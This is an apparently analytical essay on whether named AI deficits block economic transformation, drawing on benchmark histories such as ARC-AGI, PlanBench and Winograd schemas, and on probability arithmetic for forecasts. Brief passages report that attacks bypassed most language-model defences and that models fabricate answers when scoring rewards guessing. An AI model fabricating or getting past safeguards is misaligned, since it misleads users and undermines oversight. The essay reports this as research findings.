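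Asimov Press's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that current AI is good at prediction within an existing framework but isn't set up to replace that framework. The article's example is James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations unified the laws of electricity and magnetism and implied radio waves that nobody had detected. A system trained to predict the known measurements might have done so perfectly without finding radio. If the article is right, automated research will help most with developing modest methods and least with developing a new paradigm. The persistence premise is therefore most plausible when X requires a new paradigm, and a critic who relies on it has to explain why a modest method would not be enough.

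## What became of deficits named in the past

Critics have been naming missing abilities for decades, so we can check the persistence premise against past cases. The most useful cases are those in which someone also proposed a test for the ability, because we can then see whether and when systems passed it.

### Pronouns and made-up commands

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines' common sense with pairs of sentences that differ by a word. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Levesque called the pairs Winograd schemas, after an example by Terry Winograd, and thought a program could not resolve them reliably without knowing how such objects behave. In a 2016 competition the best program got 58% right. By 2019, language models further trained on similar sentences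 scored over 90%.

That year Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems. They had filtered out problems that a program could solve by noticing which words tend to occur together. The best model scored 79%, while people scored 94%. Some of the success on the original test had therefore come from word associations rather than common-sense knowledge.

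In 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks could combine familiar words in new ways. Their test, SCAN, trains a network to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In one version, the training data includes "jump" almost only on its own, and the network then has to carry out commands such as "jump twice". The networks got about 1% of these commands right. By 2020 researchers had solved SCAN with networks designed for the purpose. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google solved it with a general model, a version of GPT-3, by prompting it to break each command into shorter ones. It got at least 99% right on every version of the test. The prompt contained 14 worked examples, which supplied part of the method. But users now give models new combinations of familiar instructions all the time, and the models mostly follow them.

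### The planning dispute

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University published PlanBench, a test of planning, in 2022. Many of its problems involve rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about 35% of these. A disguised version keeps the rules but renames the actions with unrelated words such as "feast" and "attack". No ordinary language model solved more than 5% of the disguised problems, which suggested that familiar wording explained much of their success on the plain ones. In September 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o1 solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but it solved only about 24% of plain problems that needed at least 20 steps.

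Apple researchers revived the dispute in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper that tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 and ten need 1,023. The models did well on small stacks and failed almost completely on larger ones, even when the prompt included the solution procedure.

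Alex Lawsen, then at Open Philanthropy, replied that the models had run out of room to write down the Tower of Hanoi moves, and that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. He was right about the river crossings. A Spanish team repeated the experiment with solvable versions and found that models handled even very large ones easily. Lack of room explains less of the Tower of Hanoi failures. If a move takes about eight tokens, a 64,000-token limit would be too small for 13 disks, but the models were already failing at around eight to ten. The Spanish team also found that models struggled at about eight disks even when they could work in stages.

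Compounding small errors would explain part of the pattern. A model that makes one mistake per thousand moves would finish eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% and twelve disks under 2%. In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant, a technology company, got small models through a 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. Each copy of the model worked out a single move, and copies voted on each move. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the result shows that scaffolding can make execution reliable, but it doesn't show that the models could find the strategy themselves. Augusto Corrêa and colleagues tested planning itself that year and found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as a good conventional planning program. GPT-5 still did worse when they disguised the names in the problems, though the drop was smaller than in earlier models.

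### An object on a table

In a January 2022 interview with podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explained this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, GPT-3.5 was answering questions about this correctly. Its training text mostly ended in September 2021, so it could hardly have learned the answer from the interview.

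LeCun was wrong to say "never" about the question he chose. But he was also making a wider claim, that text does not teach a machine to predict physical events, and one verbal answer is weak evidence against it.

### François Chollet and ARC

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only ideas a small child has, such as counting, symmetry and objects that stay in one piece. Because every puzzle has its own rule, a system can't simply remember the answer.

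In June 2024 Chollet told Patel why he expected language models to fail (*Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*). He described a language model as a huge memory that stores patterns and fills the gaps between them. Given a familiar kind of problem, it fetches a stored procedure and puts in the new values, which is enough for school arithmetic. An ARC puzzle requires a new procedure, assembled on the spot from smaller pieces. In Chollet's view, more training adds stored procedures and makes a model more skilful, but no model can store a procedure for everything, because the world keeps changing. ARC Prize (2024), the organisation he co-founded to offer a prize for solving the puzzles, concluded that "more scale will not enable LLMs to learn new skills" and called for new architectures or algorithms that learn at test time.

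The results fitted this account. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet said scores had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. The best specialised system, which fine-tuned a small language model on each puzzle as it came, scored 34%. Chollet said the approach got only 1–2% without this step. Patel objected that many people who believed in scaling also expected models to need something like this, and thought it would be fairly simple to add. Chollet answered that it was the whole problem. He was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80% within a year.

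Six months later an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI had trained the model on the public practice puzzles, but still credits it with an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had never shown.

Chollet was right that scaling would not be enough. The Decoder reports his observation that scores barely moved even with a model as large as GPT-4.5, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) found that models without reasoning training still did poorly in March 2026. He was also right that systems would have to do more work during the test, but he misjudged the timing. OpenAI supplied the missing ingredient by training an existing kind of language model to reason at length, and that research was already well under way when he spoke to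 Patel.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced puzzles in the same format that need longer chains of reasoning. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and can take a few actions but gets no instructions, so it has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
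|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | June 2024 | Best specialised system | 34% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 (early version) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more computing power |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best commercial model | about 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | over 90% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
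| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features |

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose for several reasons. In the 2025 competition, which limited computing power, the winning team scored 24%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). That December, ARC Prize reported that the company Poetiq had reached 54% with a system that refined answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 a puzzle compared with $2.20 for Opus 4.5. Models may also have practised on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model generate puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. As evidence, it cites a Gemini model that used ARC's number-to-colour code although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

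ARC-AGI-3 guards against this by keeping 110 of its 135 games private and deliberately making them unlike the public ones. The score for each level is the ratio of the human baseline's number of actions to the AI's, squared, so an AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average human tester would get 48% on the public games under the scoring formula.

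In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that the models, which scored under 0.5%, often noticed what an action did in one place without working out the general rule. ARC Prize called this failure "False World Model". In July, the blogger Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that systems would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. GPT-6 Astra did so in September, at least with OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of symbolic rules and, with those features, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games.

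ARC Prize does not consider Astra to be AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and the real world often has neither. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current models fall short of general intelligence, but still expects agents to transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy.

### What the two harnesses measured

The 37-point difference between Astra's two scores comes from how the software handles memory. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and summarises long sessions.

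The official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. In July, OpenAI found that keeping the reasoning and summarizing the oldest part instead of dropping it raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 was tested on private games, which are harder.

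Both settings are general features that anyone using OpenAI's programming interface can turn on, and they contain no information about the games. By contrast, with a Duke University harness designed for particular games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Decoder reports that Chollet rules out harnesses made for the test but accepts general settings if companies state them and their cost.

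Astra's results suggest that it already had most of the ability the games require, but that the standard harness kept it from using what it had worked out. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, compared with 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum effort. Memory alone did not supply the ability, since a similar change left Sol at 38.3% on easier games. The fair comparison between the models uses the standard harness for both, where the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra within about two months.

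Summaries lose information, as Patel complains, but in the games in OpenAI's July experiment, a summary worked much better than dropping the oldest moves.

### Deficits that lasted

Catastrophic forgetting is the oldest unsolved deficit shown by a clear experiment. Thirty-seven years after McCloskey and Cohen's experiment with addition, developers still mostly avoid the problem by freezing the model's weights and storing its experience as text. This workaround has its own weaknesses. For example, Asawa and colleagues observed agents that formed a wrong belief early on and kept it despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

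In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change to an image too small for a person to see can make a neural network misclassify it. Such images are called adversarial examples. Researchers have proposed many defences, and others have broken most of them. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and defeated six completely and one partially. In October 2025 a team that included Carlini tested twelve recent defences for language models. Most had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations, but the team got past most of the twelve over 90% of the time.

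Fabrication has also lasted. In 2020 Joshua Maynez and colleagues found that networks trained to summarise news articles often added claims that the articles did not support. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in September 2025 that the usual way of scoring tests encourages fabrication. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. OpenAI compared two of its models on difficult factual questions. The older one answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while the newer one answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined to answer about half. So developers can reduce fabrication a lot by training a model to decline when it is unsure, but they have not eliminated it.

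Robots lacked dependable physical skill before Moravec described the problem in 1988, and Figure's robot still failed 44% of its chores in unfamiliar homes. The deficit in driving has been partly overcome. In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, three years after Brin's deadline. By spring 2025 it was providing over 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities, though most people still had no such service where they lived. Waymo's cars used detailed maps and an array of sensors, and staff could advise a car that got stuck.

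These deficits have had very different economic effects. Adversarial examples still fool image-recognition networks, but few people attack them, so phones recognise their owners' faces and factories inspect parts with cameras. Fabrication makes customers check AI's work, but they still buy AI products. In driving and housework, though, an unreliable system is nearly useless without a person to take over, so the deficits held both industries back for years.

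### Why the record misleads

A system can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. WinoGrande and the disguised planning problems showed this by changing a test's surface, which made scores fall. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* reports Chollet's stronger claim that people who write and label training data had patched many of the models' weak areas one at a time. If so, critics who publish a failure may help developers fix it without improving the models at anything else. The best defence is a new test that the developers haven't seen, and among the cases here, only ARC's designers kept producing new tests.

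The record also overrepresents abilities that are easy to test. Critics who want to persuade people choose short puzzles with definite answers, and developers can train on such puzzles. A program can usually check the answers on a good benchmark, which suits reinforcement learning, but it can't check whether a model has learned an employer's preferences over a year. Deficits that are hard to test rarely appear in lists of solved problems, so the lists make solutions look more common than they are.

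Memory distorts the record too. People who expect rapid progress still repeat LeCun's remark about GPT-5000 because it was so quickly wrong, and far fewer mention that Szegedy's discovery has held up well. Critics' lists have the opposite bias, because critics drop an ability once a system has it. Someone who reads a new list every year could conclude that nothing gets solved.

### One deficit after another

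Ege Erdil, who forecasts that full automation is decades away, gives a reason to expect long timelines even if each named deficit disappears quickly. He told Patel in April 2025 that deep learning had brought major abilities one at a time, such as expert game-playing, fluent language and then reasoning, while computing power grew enormously. Each ability could look like the main thing missing until it arrived, and then people noticed other gaps, such as staying coherent over long projects. He therefore expects more obstacles than anyone can list now, and doubts that computing power can keep growing as fast.

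The time needed to overcome the remaining obstacles depends on whether researchers must tackle them in order. Suppose five abilities are missing and each takes four years on average, roughly the gap between AlphaGo in 2016, GPT-3 in 2020 and o1 in 2024. If researchers can start on each ability only after finishing the previous one, all five take an expected 20 years. If they work on all five at once, and each missing ability has the same chance of arriving every year, the expected wait until all five have arrived is 4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about nine years.

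ARC supports part of Erdil's argument, since ARC Prize named a new deficit each time a version was solved and is now considering tests of open-ended innovation. But systems took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, 16 months on ARC-AGI-2 and six months on ARC-AGI-3. We would expect this speedup if the ability to reason through new problems helped with all three, though part of it may come from companies paying more attention to the tests.

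His argument also weakens the case that any single deficit is the obstacle. If hidden deficits keep appearing, a forecast of slow progress could be right even if the deficit the critic named was solved years earlier.

### A rough base rate

The table counts how often developers supplied a missing ability within six years of someone naming it, about the time left until Patel's 2032. The last column shows whether a general system passed or nearly passed the test in that time, then whether the ability itself had clearly arrived.

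| Ability and test | Named by | What happened | Main route | Time taken | Supplied within six years: test / ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (Winograd schemas) | Levesque, 2011 | Over 90% in 2019, less on a filtered set | Scaling | 8 years | No / no |
| Combining known words (SCAN) | Lake and Baroni, 2017 | At least 99% in 2022 | Scaling and prompting | 5 years | Yes / yes |
| Planning (PlanBench) | Kambhampati's group, 2022 | 98% in 2024, 53% with disguised names | Research | 2 years | Yes / no |
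| Physical common sense (object on a table) | LeCun, 2022 | Correct answer in about a year | Scaling | 1 year | Yes / no |
| Solving new puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Chollet, 2019 | 76–88% in 2024 | Research | 5 years | Yes / yes |
| Learning without forgetting (successive sums) | McCloskey and Cohen, 1989 | Unsolved, with workarounds | Scaffolding, in part | Over 37 years | No / no |
| Resisting tiny changes (adversarial examples) | Szegedy, 2013 | Unsolved | None | Over 13 years | No / no |
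| Avoiding fabrication (factual questions) | Maynez, 2020 | Reduced, still common | Training, in part | Over 6 years | No / no |
| Dependable physical skill (household chores) | Moravec, 1988 | 56% in unfamiliar homes | Research, in part | Over 38 years | No / no |
| Driving without a person (public service) | Dated from Brin's forecast, 2012 | Service in limited areas from 2020 | Research and scaffolding | 8 years | No / no |

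Systems passed the test in time in four of the ten cases. Only two count if systems must clearly have gained the ability itself. This stricter count excludes LeCun's table, because answering a question about physics differs from predicting events, and PlanBench, because the disguised problems remained much harder. It keeps SCAN for the reason given earlier, and ARC-AGI-1 because later models did well on two quite different successors, though practice on similar puzzles makes ARC-AGI-1 the more doubtful of the two. The three ARC tests are treated as one case because they share a designer and probably an underlying ability. Counting them separately would raise the first figure to six of twelve.

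Critics named five of the ten deficits in 2017 or later, and systems passed the tests for four of those five in time. These recent cases deserve extra weight because research now has far more money and people than it did in 1989. But most of them are short tests of language models, which are the easiest to pass. A reasonable upper end is therefore 60%, halfway between the 40% pass rate for all ten cases and the 80% rate for the recent ones.

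That gives a base rate of about 40%, with a range of 20% to 60%, for a named ability arriving within six years, and so a chance of about 60%, with a range of 40% to 80%, that it is still missing. Even if the ten cases were a random sample, four arrivals in ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 70%. But the list was deliberately chosen to include as many deficits that lasted as deficits that tests recorded as solved, and a different choice of cases would give a different figure. Evidence about a particular ability should therefore move the estimate a long way. The chance of arrival should be put near 60% for an ability that a program can test in minutes, and near 20% for one that shows only after months on a job or in an unfamiliar kitchen.

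## Putting odds on a missing-ingredient argument

A base rate for missing abilities gives odds on the persistence premise only. To judge a whole missing-ingredient argument, someone has to combine those odds with odds on the other two premises. The result is the block probability, the chance that the lack of X by itself prevents transformation by date T:

block probability = P(lack) × P(necessity, given lack) × P(persistence, given lack and necessity)

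Suppose a critic is 90% sure that current systems lack X. If they do lack it, she gives a 60% chance that AI cannot transform the economy without it. If both are true, she gives a 50% chance that X will still be missing at T. The block probability is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27. The inputs are only illustrative, but a critic can think every premise at least as likely as not and still have an argument that probably fails.

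The other 73% is made up of a 10% chance that systems already have X, a 36% chance that they lack it but don't need it, and a 27% chance that they lack it, need it, and get it in time. Each estimate depends on different evidence. A new benchmark result mainly affects the 10%, and evidence about paid work mainly affects the 36%.

The formula needs the word "given" because its probabilities depend on each other. The more confident someone is that current systems lack X, the less confident she should be that the economy needs it, as with world models. If X is necessary, companies also have more reason to supply it soon. A critic can reply that employers still pay people for the abilities researchers have found hardest to reproduce.

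### Patel's date and Kokotajlo's date

If we assume that the chance of a solution is the same every year, we can convert a forecast of even odds by one year into odds for any other year. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job like a human by 2032, seven years ahead. That implies a yearly chance of about 9.4%, since 0.906^7 is about 0.5. The chance that the ability is still missing after t years is 0.5^(t/7). The end of 2028 was three and a half years away, so the chance that the ability would still be missing then was 0.5^(3.5/7), or about 0.71.

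This leaves a 29% chance of AI learning like a human by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's own date. He stressed that his probability distributions were "super wide". He thought it made sense to prepare for a dangerous superintelligence in 2028, even though he was betting on a later date.

Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028, which implies a yearly chance of about 18%. The table shows the block probability for the end of 2028, assuming the lack premise is certain. The two values for necessity are invented. The higher one suits someone who agrees with Patel that AI without continual learning can't do whole jobs, and the lower one someone who agrees with Mowshowitz that firms would build around the deficit.

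| P(necessity) | Patel's date (0.71 still missing) | Kokotajlo's date (0.50 still missing) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Replacing Patel's date with Kokotajlo's cuts the probability of a block by less than a third, while replacing the higher value for necessity with the lower one cuts it by more than three quarters. Patel and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about dates, but they would learn more about who is right by asking how much of the economy AI could change without the missing ingredient.

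The dates matter more for later deadlines. The chance that the ability is still missing at the end of 2032 would be 0.48 using Patel's date and 0.23 using Kokotajlo's. These chances differ by a factor of about two, but the two values for necessity still differ by a factor of 4.5.

If firms take two years to adopt a new ability, a critic who doubts transformation by the end of 2032 needs X to be missing only until the end of 2030. Using Patel's date, this two-year lag raises the persistence term from 0.48 to 0.58.

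### Is the yearly chance really constant?

A constant chance fits a problem that someone might solve at any time with little warning. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sees continual learning this way. In a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* reprints, he gives a lot of weight to long timelines but thinks the limitation may hold only "until one day someone discovers a magic trick". His example of such a trick is using reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step.

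Patel thinks the yearly chance of AGI will fall sharply after 2030, because developers can't keep increasing the computing power for training more than fourfold a year and researchers will already have found the easier ideas. Both reasons apply to continual learning too. If its yearly rate halved after 2030 and the even-odds date stayed at 2032, the chance that it was still missing at the end of 2028 would be 0.68, almost the same as with a constant rate. The chance at the end of 2035 would rise from 0.35 to 0.41.

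Patel also wrote that he could hardly see how AI would learn on the job within the next few years, which suggests that his yearly chance starts low. In December 2025, he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years after a first version appeared, so his date had moved only slightly later, if at all. Mowshowitz would bet that it arrives before 2032.

A constant yearly chance fits Kokotajlo's forecast much worse. He expects automated programming to speed up research during 2028, so he puts most of his probability in that year. He therefore expected no solution by the end of 2026, and the lack of one gives him little reason to change his date. Someone who held a constant 18% yearly chance should by then have raised the probability that the ingredient would still be missing at the end of 2028 from 0.50 to 0.67.

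### What past failure says about persistence

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson proposed a way to learn from years of failure at a problem without knowing how it will be solved. He calls the results semi-informative priors because they use a little evidence about comparable projects and ignore the details of the technology. He applied the method to AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

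Davidson starts from a rule the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for events nobody has seen yet. The rule treats each year as a trial and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) applies the rule to AGI. After 65 years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 67. But in 1956, when the field was founded, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten.

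Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability, 1/N, which he chooses by looking at comparable projects. After n years of failure, in his standard version, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n). A project that starts at 1 in 100 has fallen to 1 in 200 after a century of failure. The chance of failing for another m years is:

P(still missing after m more years) = (N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1)

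This is Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that Alexander applied to new paradigms, with N − 1 years added to the problem's age. Without the added years, the rule would give far too optimistic an estimate for a new problem.

The record of named deficits suggests a value for N. If 40% of abilities arrive within six years of someone naming them, then (N − 1) / (N + 5) is 0.6 and N is 10. (Davidson's central value for AGI was 300, but a single ability should be far easier to supply than all of them.) The odds also depend on when counting starts. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989, but companies had little reason to spend heavily on the problem until language models became useful (2020 in the table). The figures assume that the ability was still missing at the end of 2026.

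| Basis for the estimate | Still missing at the end of 2028 | Still missing at the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's date, constant chance | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Patel's date, constant chance | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Davidson's method, counting from 2020 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Davidson's method, counting from 1989 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The last row probably exaggerates persistence, because it gives a year of work by a few academics in the 1990s the same weight as a year of work by the largest companies in the world. Davidson also counted trials in units of effort, so that rapid growth in effort produces many trials in a few years. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when each calendar year was a trial, 8% when each 1% increase in total research was a trial, and 15% when he counted increases in computing power.

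Davidson warns that his method ignores evidence about how close researchers are, which many people would consider the most important kind. For continual learning, the several small prototypes that exist are a reason to go below the 0.71, though it is also hard to test what a system has learned over months on a job, which supports a higher number. A range of 0.55 to 0.8 for the end of 2032 is defensible, and a critic who claims 0.95 needs a specific reason to think every current method will fail.

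### Four ingredients at once

Critics usually name more than one missing ability. Suppose a critic names four, such as world models, causal reasoning, continual learning and grounding, and each has a 0.27 probability of blocking transformative AI. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.73^4, or 0.72. If either all four block it or none do, the chance is still 0.27. The strength of the case for slow progress therefore depends on how correlated the deficits are, as well as on the estimate for each one.

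Whether each of the four is necessary depends on the same definition of transformation and on how easily the economy can work around a scarce task. Whether each stays missing depends on the same budgets and researchers, and AI that automated AI research might supply several at once. The abilities also overlap, since a world model in LeCun's sense is a kind of causal model, and a robot needs such a model to work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

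Remembering a client's preferences for a year would not enable a system to load a dishwasher, and models that prove new theorems still struggle to grasp a plate. The four names therefore seem to cover about two obstacles, learning that lasts and dependable physical skill.

Two kinds of world can illustrate a partial link between deficits. In a third of worlds, AI progress is hard and each deficit has a 0.7 chance of blocking transformation. In the rest, progress is easy and each has a 0.055 chance. Each deficit's average chance is still 0.27, but the deficits now tend to block transformation in the same worlds.

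| Number of separate deficits | Independent | Partly linked | Standing or falling together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Four | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

If the list really contains two partially linked obstacles, the answer is about 0.37, which is closer to the figure for a single ingredient than to 0.72. The four ingredients also shouldn't get equal figures, because there is almost no case that semantic grounding is necessary for economic change, and the deficit in formal causal inference has become small.

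Davidson considered a similar problem when he modelled AGI as several abilities that researchers must all achieve. If the abilities are independent, achieving some of them quickly is no reason to expect the rest soon. He called independence fairly unrealistic, but thought a model with several parts would be better than a model with one if just two of the abilities were roughly independent.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes another danger of long lists. Small overestimates of each item accumulate. If twenty independent obstacles each have a 5% chance of blocking transformation, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. If the true chance of each is 2%, the total is only 33%. Few people would notice the difference between 2% and 5% for any single item.

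Critics may also leave out obstacles that nobody has named. Patel wrote in December 2025 that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He had believed that general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning would be enough. He expects the same thing to happen by 2030, with great progress on continual learning but other, new ingredients still missing. Like Erdil's argument from hidden deficits, this is a better reason to expect slow progress in general than to think any one named ingredient is the obstacle.

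### How the figures go wrong

In August 2015 Nate Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass, with at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5^6 is about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at about 75%.

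Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy* gives his three explanations for it. First, people find it hard to change their minds enough when they only imagine that the earlier stages have been passed. Silver should have asked how likely Trump was to pass the fifth stage given that he had already won four. Second, people forget that there may be other routes to the outcome. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to make the sixth unnecessary. Third, people avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so each stage they add lowers the product.

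The fallacy makes missing-ingredient arguments look weaker than they are, because every premise must hold. Suppose an optimist says the deficit will persist only if scaling, scaffolding, modest research and automated research all fail to fix it, and gives each failure a 70% chance. The product is 24%. But if scaling and scaffolding have both failed, the deficit is probably hard to fix, so the other routes are more likely to fail too. With conditional chances of 70%, 85%, 85% and 90%, the product is 46%.

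Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct here because the conclusion depends on all three premises, so Yudkowsky's advice not to use the method at all goes too far. A sensible precaution is to estimate the block probability directly before calculating it. If the two figures differ a lot, at least one is wrong.

A different mistake is to make a premise true by definition. Patel's date of 2032 is for AI that learns "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" in any white-collar work. Current systems almost certainly lack that ability and may well lack it for years. But AI could probably transform the economy without matching human learning in every office job. A weaker ability, such as remembering a client's preferences for several months, is more plausibly necessary but will probably arrive sooner.

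With invented figures for lack, necessity and persistence, in that order, the probability of a block might be 1.0 × 0.3 × 0.71 = 0.21 under the strict definition of the ability and 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.19 under the weaker one. A critic who takes lack and persistence from the strict definition but necessity from the weaker one gets 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.71 = 0.43, about twice what either definition justifies.

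Even careful figures assume that the argument itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discussed this problem for estimates of catastrophic risk. Their formula is:

P(event) = P(event, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event, if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall chance is just over one in a million. Flaws are common enough for this to matter. They cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results had errors.

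Ord and colleagues divide possible faults into the background theory, the particular model and the calculation. For a missing-ingredient argument, the theory is that X is a single thing a system either has or lacks, which is doubtful for an ability that comes in degrees. The model includes the assumption that the yearly chance is constant. If the theory and model each have a 90% chance of being adequate, and the arithmetic has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has about an 80% chance of being sound. Suppose the block probability is 0.3 if the argument is unsound.

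| Calculated block probability | After allowing for a faulty argument |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 0.97 | 0.84 |

The correction barely changes a moderate estimate, but it makes extreme ones hard to defend. It applies equally to a critic who is 99% sure of every premise and to an enthusiast who thinks there is a 1% chance that continual learning will matter.

### The same test for fast forecasts

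Arguments for early transformation also multiply several steps together, so they deserve the same treatment. Kokotajlo, for example, dates superhuman programming to roughly early 2028 and humanlike learning to the end of that year. If each has even odds of arriving on time, the chance of humanlike learning by its date with the programming milestone met and the chance without it must add up to 100%. If the chance without the milestone is 20%, the chance with it must be 80%. Kokotajlo therefore has to be confident that automated programming would speed up research enough to solve continual learning within months.

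Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI surpasses the best programmers by the end of 2028. If it does, she gives a 50% chance that faster research supplies the other abilities by 2030, and if that happens too, a 40% chance that the economy is transformed by 2032. The product is 0.10. These figures are invented too, and a sceptic could misuse them as Silver did, by estimating the last step from the rate at which firms adopt today's AI. He might then choose 10% for that step and get a product of 0.025. But the last step assumes AI that can already do nearly everything people do on a computer, and firms might adopt that AI much faster.

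Transformation might also come by another route. If it had a 5% chance even when one of these steps failed, the total would rise from 0.10 to about 0.15. This is why we can't infer much about a forecast from the low probability of a detailed scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who helped write the scenario, says that its timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, but the team still thought 2027 was close to the most likely single year. The most likely year can come well before the median, because the remaining probability may stretch over decades. Lifland also suggests that a story built from the most likely event at every step might contain too few surprises.

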